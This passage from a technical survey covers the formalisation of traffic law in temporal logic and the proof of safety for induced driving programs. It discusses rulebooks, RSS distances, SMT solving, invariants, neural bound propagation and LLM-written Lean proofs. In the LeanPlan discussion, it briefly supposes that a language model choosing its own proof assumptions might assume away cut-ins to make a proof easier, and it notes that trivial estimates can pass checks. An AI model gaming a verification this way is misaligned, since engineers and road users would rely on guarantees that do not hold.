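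A time limit avoids both problems. Metric temporal logic attaches time intervals to the operators, so an engineer could write G (safe-to-return → F[0,5] merging), which gives the car five seconds to start its return. The law doesn't set this limit, so the engineer has to choose it.

Maierhofer and colleagues used an interval for the following-distance rule, to deal with a driver who cuts in and makes the gap too small. Slightly simplified, their formula is:

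G (same-lane ∧ in-front ∧ ¬O[0,3] cut-in-starts → safe-distance)

O[0,3] means "at some moment in the past three seconds". The formula therefore requires the car to keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane, except one that started cutting in less than three seconds ago. It sets no limit on the gap to that vehicle during those three seconds, so a separate requirement would be needed to keep the car from closing in further.

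A formula can be well formed and still have the wrong meaning. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives G (intersection → F green) as an example of a driving rule. The formula requires a green light at some point after the car enters the intersection, so a car that drives through on red satisfies it as long as the light later turns green. A solver could therefore prove that a program meets this requirement even if the program runs every red light.

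### Scoring violations and ranking rules

So far each formula is either true or false for a given drive. Signal temporal logic, which works with measured quantities such as gaps and speeds, can also give the drive a robustness score for how far it is from breaking or meeting the rule. For "the gap is at least 56.5 metres", the score at one moment is the gap minus 56.5. If the gap is 70, 60, 52 and 58 metres at four successive moments, the scores are 13.5, 3.5, −4.5 and 1.5. The score for "always" is the lowest of these, −4.5 metres, and the score for "at some point" is the highest. Similarly, "and" takes the lower of two scores and "or" takes the higher.

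Scoring how far a candidate program misses a requirement helps the search. A candidate that misses by half a metre scores better than one that misses by 30 metres, whereas a true-or-false check would fail both. But the score for "always" ignores duration, so a brief dip in the gap to 52 metres scores the same as a minute at 52 metres. Combining rules also means comparing metres with metres per second, so someone has to decide how many metres of missing gap are as bad as driving 1 m/s over the speed limit.

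*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) expresses motorway hazards from the standard in signal temporal logic and uses the RSS distance to define danger.

When a car cannot obey every rule, its rules need an order of priority. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook is a ranked set of rules, each of which assigns a possible outcome a number for how badly that outcome breaks the rule. The ranking then determines which outcomes are better.

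Suppose a parked lorry blocks a lane edged by a solid white line. The car can wait indefinitely, or cross the line for four seconds when nothing is coming. Neither plan causes a collision, so the choice depends on the next rule in the ranking. The car waits if "do not cross a solid line" ranks above "make progress", and goes round the lorry if the order is reversed.

Zhang and colleagues use weighted penalties instead of a ranking. With a penalty of 100 for a collision and 1 for each second across the line, a plan that spends 101 seconds across the line scores worse than one with a collision. A strict ranking prevents such trades, but it makes even the smallest violation of a higher rule worse than any violation of a lower one. If keeping a safe gap ranks above clearing the way for an ambulance, the car must block the ambulance to avoid being one centimetre too close to the car ahead. A rulebook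 can also leave two rules unranked, so it may not determine which of two plans is better.

The law does not always rank conflicting rules. At a motorway merge, German law gives priority to traffic on the main carriageway, but where a lane ends it also requires drivers to let each other in alternately (the zip merge). Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, found that these two rules contradict each other because the StVO does not make the zip merge an exception to the right of way. After a crash during such a merge, courts often divide the blame, which does not tell a programmer which rule should take priority. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes combining formalised rules in one model to find such conflicts automatically.

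RSS is designed to avoid one source of conflict. It sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration for each nearby vehicle, and the car obeys the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if the model also required the car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

### Words that have no threshold

Courts have supplied some of the missing numbers. A driver in Germany may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed, and court rulings have set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used 10 km/h for them too.

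Maierhofer and colleagues had to choose some thresholds themselves. They count traffic as congested when at least three vehicles ahead in the lane are doing 10 km/h or less. A car impedes the flow if it drives at least 54 km/h below the speed it could be doing. On an empty motorway with a 120 km/h limit, a car doing 70 km/h would therefore comply, though a court might well disagree.

Rules against hindering others are particularly hard to translate. According to Rizaldi and colleagues' legal analysis, a car moving left to overtake may make the driver behind slow down, as long as that driver can do so safely, but a car returning to the right must not force anyone to brake. The formulas express both rules as "keep a safe distance". A car could therefore return at a distance that passes the check, then slow down gently and make the driver behind brake.

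Exceptions are easier to handle if the law lists them. Esterle and colleagues split each rule into a condition and a consequence, then add "and no exception applies" to the condition. This works for the ban on overtaking on the right, which does not apply in an acceleration lane. The ban also does not apply in dense traffic, but they found no density value that an automated vehicle could use, so they defined dense traffic as at least eight other vehicles within 20 metres.

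Some exceptions depend on a human driver judging at the time that the circumstances legally justify breaking a rule. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) points out that an automated vehicle has no human making that decision on the road, so its designers have to set the general rules when they build it.

A project by researchers with a car manufacturer, a law firm and the company BTC Embedded Systems formalised 111 German rules for motorway driving while keeping their vagueness explicit, according to the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023). The project wrote each rule in two versions, one to detect cases that definitely satisfy the rule and one to detect cases that definitely violate it. For "sufficient distance", the first might detect gaps above 60 metres and the second gaps below 20, with a court left to judge anything in between. The first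 version is better suited to proofs, because a car proved to avoid definite violations could still drive in the disputed range.

Whether the law should become more precise is debatable. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic rules are vague because courts have to decide cases with little evidence, and that this reason weakens when vehicles record everything around them. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe reasonable care as a social norm that changes as courts decide new cases. A fixed number would need updating whenever the norm changed.

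### How often human drivers break the formulas

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their formulas against more than 2,500 vehicles from the highD motorway recordings, each followed for several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.92% |
| Speed limits | 77.92% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.93% |
| No faster than traffic on the left | 99.17% |
| No impeding the flow | 99.79% |
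| All evaluated rules | 36.56% |

Three further rules, on stopping, reversing and emergency lanes, had 100% compliance only because the relevant situations never arose.

Almost two thirds of the vehicles (63.4%) broke at least one rule. The violation rates for the separate rules add up to 65.3%, so at most about 2% of vehicles broke more than one. Compliance with the distance rule was low, and many of the violations probably came from drivers closing quickly on slower vehicles. The rule requires only 7 metres between two cars at 20 m/s, but 35 metres if the car behind is doing 30 m/s.

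In recordings of busy merges, Esterle and colleagues found that drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time in Germany and about 4% in China. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left too little distance to the vehicle behind. About 1% of vehicles broke the zip-merge rule in Germany and just over 2% in China.

The recordings are also the training data for program induction, so a program that accurately reproduced the highD drivers would break the distance rule as they did. A high violation rate can also mean that the formula is wrong. Esterle and colleagues treat a rate close to 100% as a sign of a probable error, and replaying recorded drives helped them find mistakes in their own definitions.

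### Language models as translators of traffic law

Formalising 111 rules by hand, for one type of road in one country, takes a lot of expert work. Language models are now the most common way to translate ordinary language into temporal logic, and they outperform earlier neural translators on shared benchmarks, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026).

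In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on 20 rules about the solid white line, all drawn from German court decisions. Some are quite unusual, such as one that forbids crossing the line to identify someone whose offence did no harm. The model had to write each rule in Prolog, a logic programming language, and people judged whether the code would run and had the right meaning.

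Zin and colleagues compared three ways of prompting a model to translate 20 driving rules into logic. The first gave the model the rules in their ordinary wording and 19 worked examples, and it got 12 rules right (60%). The second also used examples but rewrote the rules in a more regular form of English, and the model got 11 right (55%). The third gave no examples but told the model to identify who must do what, describe the road scene, write the logic and explain it, and the model got 15 right (75%). Compared with the first method, the third gained four rules and lost one, which is too small a difference on 20 rules to be confident that it is better.

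Some errors changed the meaning of a rule. With ordinary wording, the model described a lane for traffic going straight ahead *or* turning left as a lane for traffic doing both. All three methods failed on a rule that a driver must not start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. The model did not connect the width of the lane to the ban.

Better models will probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they cannot find a number that is not in the law. GPT-4.1 often translated a vague phrase into a condition such as `safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle)` without defining it. Such code can count as a faithful translation, but it cannot check a drive. The target language, Prolog, has no built-in operators for time, so rules like "stop until the light turns green" tended to become permanent bans. The model handled many "unless" clauses correctly but did not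 consistently establish which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

The best method still got one rule in four wrong, so a person needs to check every translation. Maierhofer and colleagues make this check easier by first writing the precise rule in ordinary language, with its conditions and exceptions, so that lawyers can review it before anyone writes a formula.

### What regulators ask for in late 2026

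UNECE's June 2026 regulation on automated driving systems (No. 185) requires a system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". According to the UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must provide a safety management system, an evaluation of their test methods, and a safety case, which is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The paper gives early 2027 as the expected date for the regulation to come into force. A companion global regulation takes effect through each country's own rules.

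The new framework states few of its requirements as formulas and mostly leaves manufacturers to write their own precise requirements and defend them. A draft guidance document from May 2026 adds explanations and examples but no obligations. UNECE's older regulation on automated lane keeping gives a following distance that a computer can check, but it covers a much narrower task.

The UK's draft safety principles, published in June 2026, similarly use the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver. The government had asked the public and industry what this meant, but no clear definition emerged, so it based the principles on types of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and interacting well with other road users. Two government agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, so at least some of the assessment will rest on an examiner's judgement. The consultation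 was open until 9 September, and the final principles are due before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

The first of the ten draft principles, as listed by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, is to follow traffic laws and the Highway Code. This brings in every vague term in those texts, which complicates checking what looks like the easiest of the ten to check.

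Industry standards also focus on process. ISO 26262 covers electronic faults and software bugs, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observed in 2017 that a car with no faults can still crash because of a bad decision, and that no standard covered this. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design or sensors are not good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers safety-related AI components in road vehicles. Both describe how to find hazards, reduce the risk and justify what remains, but neither supplies a rule such as the 56.5-metre gap.

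Manufacturers still have a reason to write such rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that it would take about 30 billion miles to demonstrate a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours by driving alone. They add that any change to the planning software would restart the count. A proof could therefore be valuable evidence in a safety case, but the manufacturer would have to convince the regulator that the formula, with its assumed response time and braking, describes careful driving.

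## Proving that a driving program meets a requirement

Once a requirement is written as a formula, an engineer can try to prove that a program always satisfies it. The proof tools work only on formulas, so the engineer has to translate the program into one as well.

### From code to a formula

The rule induced from four observations, *brake if the gap is below 2 times the speed*, has two branches. Write g for the gap, v for the speed and B for "the car brakes". The program becomes a formula with one case per branch:

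(g < 2v and B) or (g ≥ 2v and not B)

This formula is true for exactly those combinations of g, v and B that can occur when the program runs.

For the requirement, take the RSS following distance with the assumptions behind the 56.5-metre example. If both cars travel at speed v, the distance simplifies to

d = v² ÷ 16 + 1.5v + 1.5

The program must brake whenever g is below d, at any speed up to 30 metres per second (108 km/h).

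The engineer then gives an SMT solver the program's formula and the negation of the requirement, which is "g < d and not B". If no numbers make both true, the requirement holds for every gap and speed in the range. Here the solver could return a speed of 20 m/s and a gap of 45 metres as a counterexample, since the car should be braking at any gap below 56.5 metres.

The same method works for longer programs, but there are more cases to check. Ten if-statements in a row can produce 1,024 paths through the code, and each stored sensor reading adds another unknown to the formula. An engineer can replace a loop that always runs five times with five copies of its contents, but a loop with no fixed limit needs another method. The formula also usually treats speeds and gaps as exact numbers, while the car's computer rounds them, so a requirement that holds with no margin in the formula may fail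 slightly in the car.

### Repairing the braking rule with counterexamples

The search can treat the counterexample as a fifth observation, in which the car brakes at 20 m/s with a gap of 45 metres. For rules of the form "brake if the gap is below k times the speed", this means k must be above 2.25. But the safe distance at 30 m/s is 102.75 metres, so k must be at least 3.425 to meet the whole requirement, and it can be at most 3 to match the driver who kept going at 20 m/s with a gap of 60 metres. No rule of this form can therefore both meet the requirement and match the record.

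Suppose the engineer gives the requirement priority and lets the search ignore the two moments when the driver kept going. The table shows how the search proceeds from there.

| Brake if the gap is below | Solver's result | Brakes where the driver kept going? |
|---|---|---|
| 2v | Fails at 20 m/s and 45 m | No |
| 3.5v | Fails at 0.5 m/s and 2 m | Yes, both times |
| 1.5 + 3.4v | No counterexample up to 30 m/s | Yes, both times |
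| v² ÷ 16 + 1.5v + 1.5 | No counterexample | No |

The second rule fails only below about 0.77 m/s, because its threshold shrinks to zero with the speed while the safe distance stays above zero, since RSS allows for the rear car accelerating before it responds. Adding a constant of 1.5 metres fixes this. The third rule's threshold exceeds the safe distance by 1.9v − v² ÷ 16, which is never negative at speeds up to 30.4 m/s. However, the rule brakes below 69.5 metres at 20 m/s and below 28.7 metres at 8 m/s, whereas the driver kept going at 60 and 20 metres respectively.

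No straight-line threshold can both agree with the driver and meet the requirement. It would have to be at most 60 metres at 20 m/s to agree with the driver, and at least 102.75 metres at 30 m/s to meet the requirement. Any line within both limits is at −25.5 metres or lower at zero speed, where the requirement needs at least 1.5 metres. The search therefore has to move to a longer template with a speed-squared term, and the fourth rule meets both conditions.

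In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a search proposes a program, a solver looks for a case where the program violates the requirement, and each case it finds becomes a new example for the search.

In this case the requirement largely determined the rule. The final rule is the requirement written as a program, so proving it correct is trivial. The driver's record only excluded rules that were too cautious, and together with the requirement it allowed only thresholds between 56.5 and 60 metres at 20 m/s. With the looser assumptions that give a safe distance of 7 metres at that speed, the driver's behaviour would have had much more influence on the rule.

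The proof also covers only cars travelling at equal speeds. If the car ahead is doing 10 m/s and the follower 20 m/s, the safe distance rises to 75.25 metres, but the fourth rule does not brake at a gap of 60 metres. The rule has no term for the speed of the car ahead, so it cannot adjust for the difference. A full proof would need that speed in the policy language and the complete RSS formula in the requirement.

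### Two properties of the racing program

The output of the TORCS acceleration program depends on the car's current position across the track and the five latest engine-speed readings. Verma and colleagues proved that this output lies between −54.53 and 53.03, assuming that engine speed stays between 0 and 1 and track position between −1 and 1.

One can check this by hand with interval arithmetic, which replaces each quantity with the range of values it can take. For example, if the target is 0.44, the error (target − RPM) lies between −0.56 and 0.44, so 3.97 times the error lies between −2.22 and 1.75.

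| Term | Target 0.44 | Target 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.97 × current error | −2.22 to 1.75 | −2.38 to 1.59 |
| 0.01 × sum of five errors | −0.03 to 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.02 |
| 48.79 × (previous RPM − current RPM) | −48.79 to 48.79 | −48.79 to 48.79 |
| Total | −51.04 to 50.56 | −51.20 to 50.40 |

The output therefore lies between about −51.2 and 50.6, slightly inside the published limits. Both results are correct, since a proved bound can be wider than the true range but never narrower. The hand calculation is also a little too wide, because its highest total occurs only if the previous engine speed is 1 in the last term and 0 in the sum, which is impossible. The error here is only about 0.01, but in a long program such errors can accumulate until the bound is too wide to be useful.

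Verma and colleagues admit that these bounds are not very useful in TORCS, because the simulator already limits every command to a fixed range. They present the proof as a demonstration that could matter in other settings.

Their second property is that if the changes between recent engine-speed readings add up to less than 0.006, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. A hand calculation confirms this too. The last term can contribute at most 48.79 × 0.006, or 0.29, and the first about 0.02. A switch between the two targets adds 0.16, for a total just under 0.48. They proved a similar property for a steering program, with a limit of 0.11. An engineer would want to know this about a real car, though the guarantee doesn't hold when the readings jump, as they might with a faulty sensor.

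Neither property mentions the track. A program could satisfy both and drive straight into a wall.

### Collisions need a model of the road

The bounds on acceleration depend only on the program, so a solver can prove them from the code. "The car never collides" is a claim about the closed loop, where the program's actions change what it observes next. To prove it, an engineer also needs formulas for how the car responds to commands and for what other road users might do.

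It helps to split the work into two proofs. For the braking rule, the solver shows that the program brakes whenever RSS requires it, and a separate proof about RSS shows that such braking prevents a collision. The proof about RSS can then be reused for every program that passes the solver's check. But it relies on two facts that are not in the code. The car must respond within one second, including the time to compute a decision and build up brake pressure, and the brakes must then produce a deceleration of at least 4 m/s².

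In the most realistic example, *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, König, Heinzemann and colleagues checked part of a motorway planner that Bosch and Volkswagen's software company Cariad were developing. The planner was written by hand, but the method would apply equally to an induced program. The researchers' tools automatically translated more than 1,000 lines of C++ lane-change decision code into formulas and combined them with a model of a straight three-lane motorway. Once per simulated second, every other car can have any whole-number acceleration from −8 to 6 m/s² and can start or abandon a lane change. The model excludes only moves that would leave the planner's car unable to avoid a crash by staying in its lane and braking immediately.

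The checker found two ways the planner could cause a crash. In one, the planner tracked only the nearest car ahead, which was pulling out of the lane and speeding up while another car, further ahead, braked hard. The planner treated the departing car as a sign that the road was clearing and accelerated. In the other, the planner checked only the neighbouring lane, so it missed a car moving into the same space from the lane beyond. König and colleagues replayed both crashes with the full driving software to confirm that they were real faults. They say ordinary testing would also have found them, but with far more effort.

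Searching for crashes within a limited number of steps took about a minute or less with two other cars and about 20 minutes with ten. This kind of search can find a fault but cannot prove that there is none. A search that can prove it took 30 seconds with one other car, between one and seven hours with two, and 5.7 days with four. These figures understate the time needed because they leave out runs that the team gave up on after days or weeks. They also don't show how long a successful proof would take, because every run on the real planner was expected to end in a counterexample.

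After fixing both faults, König and colleagues obtained a proof for a simplified planner of about 100 lines. They say it is unclear what such a proof means for a real car, because the model assumes perfect sensors, perfect control and one-second steps. If the model is wrong, an engineer can expose a false counterexample by replaying it in a better simulator, but a proof provides no run to replay.

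Few researchers have formally verified controller code from a practical driving system, according to *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), a paper on the open-source driving system Autoware. Induced programs would at least be the right kind of input for verification tools. König and colleagues consider it infeasible to run their tools on a deep neural network, even though the network could in principle be written as C++.

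### Invariants cover drives of any length

A drive has no fixed number of steps, so an engineer cannot write them all out. The engineer can instead use an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. It therefore holds for as long as the drive lasts.

Suppose a car is braking at 4 m/s² towards a stationary queue, and we want to prove that the gap g never falls below zero. This claim is not an invariant by itself, because a car doing 20 m/s with 1 metre to go satisfies it now but breaks it a moment later. The stronger condition v² ≤ 8g, where v is the car's speed, is an invariant. It holds at the start if the speed is at most 20 m/s and the gap is at least 50 metres, because v² is then at most 400 and 8g is at least 400. Braking for t seconds reduces both v² and 8g by 8vt − 16t², so the condition still holds after each step. It also rules out a collision,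 because v² is never negative and so g can't be either.

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) automated the search for such conditions. Its tool looks for a function E of the car's state that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases from one step to the next. In the queue example, E is v² − 8g. The tool starts with a polynomial with unknown coefficients, usually up to the fourth power, and uses a constraint solver to find coefficients that give E all three properties.

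The program comes from a trained network, as in NDPS, but the proof is part of the search:

1. The system looks for a simple formula that imitates the network, usually a weighted sum of the state's quantities. It nudges the weights in a random direction and its opposite, drives with both versions, and moves the weights towards the better one. Unsafe states carry a large penalty.
2. The solver looks for an invariant that proves this formula safe from every starting state.
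3. If it finds none, the system halves the range of starting states around one chosen point and tries again with a new formula.
4. If it finds one, the system stores the formula with its invariant. It then looks for a starting state that no stored invariant covers and repeats the process from there.

The result is a program with one branch per invariant. If the first invariant holds, the program uses the first formula; if not, it checks the second, and so on. A "counterexample" in this loop is a starting state for which the system has no proof yet, and it may not lead to a crash. The loop may run forever, because the range of starting states can keep shrinking.

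Zhu and colleagues obtained a proved program for each of their 15 test problems, four of which involve vehicles. They also used each program as a guard that overrides the network when necessary, and the fifth column shows the computing time this added. The last two columns give the average number of steps the vehicles needed to settle into steady driving.

| Task | Quantities in the state | Branches | Synthesis time | Added computing time | Steps, guarded network | Steps, program alone |
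|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying out of roadside canals | 4 | 1 | 185 s | 4.7% | 146 | 514 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 1 | 183 s | 8.7% | 375 | 644 |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 4 | 609 s | 3.2% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 1 | 1,217 s | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |

Twenty minutes is fast for a platoon of eight cars, but the program alone settled more slowly in every case and took 3.5 times as many steps in the canal task. As with the TORCS programs, using a simple formula reduces performance somewhat.

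The polynomial's highest power strongly affects both whether the tool finds an invariant and how much computing time the guard adds. For the canal task, the tool found no invariant within two hours when Zhu and colleagues limited the polynomial to squares, but it took only 24 seconds with fourth powers. Verification took about as long with eighth powers, but the added computing time rose from 7% to 27% because the guard has to evaluate the polynomial while the car drives. For the eight-car platoon, squares were enough, and the tool ran out of time with eighth powers. An engineer would have to find the right setting by trial and error.

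These proofs depend on equations for the vehicle's motion, which the method approximates in steps of a hundredth of a second. The equations can include limited disturbances, and the lane-keeping proof treats the curve of the road as a disturbance. If the equations change, the program needs a new proof, though this can be quick. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole in a pole-balancing task, finding a new program and proving it took 239 seconds, while training the network had taken at least 1,500. None of the four vehicle tasks includes a pedestrian, a junction or a driver who cuts in.

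### Decision trees

Decision trees suit these tools because each leaf is one case with simple conditions. Bastani and colleagues chose trees for this reason and proved that a repaired tree never loses at Pong. Their proof is closed-loop, meaning that it covers the ball's movement as well as the tree's decisions.

Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues applied the idea to driving in *Can you trust your autonomous car?* (2021). They trained a network with safety distances built into the task, then extracted a decision tree from it by a method designed to keep the tree safe. They report that the tree was safer than the network, and they proved that the policy avoids every catastrophic event when the car follows linearised equations. These equations replace the curved relationships in a car's motion with straight lines. The approximation is accurate for gentle manoeuvres but less accurate for hard braking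 or sharp steering, when a safety proof matters most.

Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, proved that verifying the safety of such policies is undecidable in general, even when the controlled system moves in the simplest way. This means no algorithm can give the right answer for every tree and every such system. If the drive has a fixed length, the problem becomes solvable but is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an algorithm for such problems that is fast in every case. Dividing time into steps makes proofs easier, but Schilling and colleagues point out that it weakens the guarantee, since the real car also moves between the steps. It may still be possible to prove that a particular tree is safe, but a tool that works on some trees may never finish on others.

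*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works in the opposite direction. It starts with a formal model of a highway simulator, calculates which actions are safe in each situation, and then builds decision trees to explain the result to people. One test in these trees is whether the car has enough distance left to slow to the speed of the vehicle in front. The calculation for three lanes took less than 50 seconds, but the model had to reproduce a quirk of the simulator, in which the car's speed after a lane change depends on its previous action. Special cases, such as moving to the right-hand lane, braking there and returning to the middle, also made the tree larger, so an exact account of what is safe can be long even for a simulated road that looks empty.

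### Proving limits on a neural driver directly

If engineers could verify neural networks directly, they would have less reason to induce programs. When Verma and colleagues published their racing program in 2018, a leading verifier had handled networks only half as wide as the one they had trained.

The tools have improved since then. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, calculated limits on four networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. The networks range from 5,152 to 101,888 units and control only the steering. The car travels at a constant 20 miles per hour.

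The method, called bound propagation, resembles the interval arithmetic used on the racing program. It takes a range of inputs and works out, layer by layer, the range of values each unit can produce. Each unit passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, which puts a kink in its response. The method encloses the kink between two straight lines, so the final steering range may be wider than the true range but always contains it.

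The hard part is choosing the range of inputs. If each pixel could vary independently by enough to turn day into night, the range would include images that no camera could take. Ghalan and colleagues instead rendered each point on the route twice, once in clear weather and once in fog, at night or with a low sun. They considered every blend of the two images, from 0% to 100%. Because a single number describes the blend, the calculation takes only minutes.

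A network passed if the bad conditions could not shift its steering by more than 0.84 degrees on average along the route, compared with its steering in clear weather. Ghalan and colleagues tested twelve combinations of network, road and bad condition. Five passed, and in all five the car also stayed in its lane in the simulator. In the seven that did not pass, the car left its lane in five and drove without trouble in two. In those two, the steering shift could exceed the limit only if the strength of the fog or darkness changed from point to point along the road.

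This proves a property of a neural driver, but it does not prove that the car stays in its lane. The limit of 0.84 degrees depends on how long a steering error lasts, and Ghalan and colleagues estimated that duration from test drives on only one of the two roads. Errors to the left and right can also cancel out in the average. On the second road, a network trained only in clear weather left its lane in full fog and in full low sun, even though its average error was only 69% and 37% of the limit. It failed the formal test because of intermediate blends, where the error reached 101% and 187% of the limit. Ghalan and colleagues say the failed test explains the failed drives, but those drives took place at full strength, where the network was within the limit.

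Bound propagation starts from the image itself, which proofs about programs leave out. The braking rule takes the gap and the speed as given, so its proof guarantees nothing about the car's braking if a camera misjudges the gap in fog. But while bound propagation shows how far fog can change the steering, it doesn't establish whether the steering was right to begin with. The networks are also far smaller than the end-to-end models that companies put on the road.

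### Language models that write programs with proofs

Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, also used counterexamples to guide a language model, on planning puzzles such as stacking blocks and transporting lift passengers. The model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes a program that scores each state of a puzzle. A simple search then keeps moving to a state with a lower score, and the desired property is that it always reaches the goal without getting stuck.

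A checker looks for a state where every move leads to an equal or higher score. When it finds one, it stops and gives the model that state and the scores around it. The model needed 3.4 attempts per run on average, while the best earlier method always generated 25 programs. Checking took about 11 minutes per type of puzzle, compared with 206 hours of processor time before. But the checker examined only the training puzzles, and it counted a puzzle as passed if it found no failure within 30 seconds, so the results are good evidence that the final programs meet the requirement but do not prove it.

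*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write a program that estimates how many steps remain to the goal, along with a proof that the estimate is never too high. With such an estimate, a standard search method is certain to find the shortest solution. The model writes both in Lean, a language for programs and mathematical proofs, and a small, trusted part of Lean checks every step of the proof. The proof is about the same code that later runs. A separate script rejects the result if the model has added new axioms or used commands that skip part of a proof.

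The proofs are much like invariants. For the lift puzzle, the estimate is twice the number of waiting passengers, plus the number on board, plus the number of floors the lift still has to visit. The model has to prove that the estimate is zero at the goal and that no action lowers it by more than one. The estimate therefore can't exceed the number of steps left, however many passengers and floors there are.

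LeanPlan produced a program and a complete proof for all 13 types of puzzle, three of which were new and could not have been in the model's training data. This took about 70 minutes and $17 per type on average. The programs solved 348 of 1,170 test puzzles within the time limit, compared with 272 for a leading conventional planner. At least for problems like these, writing the proof is therefore no longer the bottleneck it was when each one needed an expert.

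Driving differs from these puzzles in several ways that affect the proof. The puzzles have separate states and exact rules, and each action always has the same result. A car moves continuously, so the proof would need equations of motion, as in the work of Zhu and colleagues. Braking on a wet road can lead to a range of speeds, and other drivers make their own choices, so each step of the proof would have to cover every outcome the model of the road allows. The complete state of each puzzle is also known, while a car has only estimates from its sensors.

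The assumptions need even more care. LeanPlan lets the language model choose what its proof assumes, provided that all the training puzzles satisfy the assumptions. It checks the assumptions against each new puzzle before starting and refuses the puzzle if any of them fails, which happened in three of the 1,170 tests. A car cannot check in advance that the vehicle ahead will never brake harder than 8 m/s², and it cannot refuse to continue halfway round a bend. A model that chose its own assumptions might also make the proof easier by assuming that nobody ever cuts in. People would have to set the assumptions first, and the car would need a safe response for when one turns out to be false.

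They would also have to measure whether the program drives well, because a program that never moves the car out of its parking space is easy to prove safe. LeanPlan's proof check has the same limitation. An estimate that is always zero is never too high, so it would pass the check without helping the search. Pereira and colleagues exclude such programs by requiring good results on the training puzzles.

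## Induced programs as recognisers, checkers and test scenarios

An induced program can also evaluate driving by a person or another system. Test teams collect more recorded and simulated driving than anyone can watch, so they need software that finds manoeuvres such as overtakes and reports which ones were dangerous. In his October 2017 Foretellix post on program induction, Yoav Hollander suggested learning such software from examples.

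### Hollander's proposal

It is hard to write a rule for what counts as an overtake, and harder still to write one for whether an overtake was too risky or too timid. A neural network trained on labelled examples might do both. But Hollander thought it felt wrong to give up written rules when some requirements are black and white, such as not hitting the car you are overtaking. He proposed this instead:

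1. Program induction produces a program that describes what an overtake is.
2. An engineer edits the program and gives it adjustable parameters. The result is a recogniser, which finds overtakes in other drives.
3. People sort many recorded overtakes into good, somewhat bad (too timid, for instance) and bad. Induction then produces programs that describe the somewhat bad and bad ones, ideally building on the first program.
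4. An expert inspects these programs and turns them into a checker.

The checker could start with only the collision rule and treat all other behaviour as a grey area. Induction would sort that behaviour into groups and describe each group with a small program, which an engineer could turn into another check.

Hollander's second example is a roundabout. From recordings of cars entering it, induction might produce a model, M1, in which a car waits if another car is nearby in the circle and otherwise goes. Engineers can turn M1 into a test scenario and vary its values, for instance by placing the other car close but not very close. Some later recordings might not fit M1 because a police car is approaching with its siren on and everyone gives way. Ideally, induction would then produce M2, which is M1 plus an exception for the siren. The exception is a short, readable description of something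 the tests had left out, so engineers can make it a scenario too and combine it with others. Hollander had the impression that people at Waymo had to generalise each such discovery by hand.

He judged that program induction was not ready for this in 2017. Researchers have since built several of the pieces.

### Finding a query from a few labelled clips

Quivr, which Mell, Bastani and colleagues (2023) present in *Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples*, comes close to Hollander's recogniser. Tracking software first turns video into trajectories, which give each vehicle's position and motion frame by frame. A query is a small program that either matches a trajectory or doesn't. This one finds a car A that turns into a lane where car B is driving:

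`(InLane1(A) ; Any ; InLane2(A)) ∧ InLane2(B)`

The semicolon means "followed by", and ∧ means that both sides match the same stretch of time. So A is in lane 1, then anything may happen, then A is in lane 2, and B is in lane 2 throughout. People supply the predicates, such as InLane1, and mark the lanes for each camera. Some predicates contain a threshold, such as a maximum distance between two cars.

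Quivr goes through sketches, which here are queries with the thresholds left blank, and looks for thresholds that agree with the labels. It saves time by using the fact that raising a threshold can only make a query harder to match. (A maximum distance becomes a minimum if one puts a minus sign in front of it.)

Mell and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of two moments each. A car that drives at 0.5 and then 0.8 should match, and a car that drives at 0.9 and then 0.6 should not. The sketch is "speed at least p, then speed at least q". If we raise p and q together from 0 to 1, the wanted clip stops matching above 0.5 and the unwanted clip above 0.6. Quivr can therefore discard every pair with both thresholds above 0.5, which would reject the wanted clip, and every pair with both at 0.6 or below, which would accept the unwanted one. This step removes 60% of the possible pairs. Repeating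 it on the rest leads to the solutions, which have p at 0.5 or below and q above 0.6 and at most 0.8. Earlier methods used trial and error to find the value at which a clip stops matching. Quivr calculates it directly, which made the search about five times faster.

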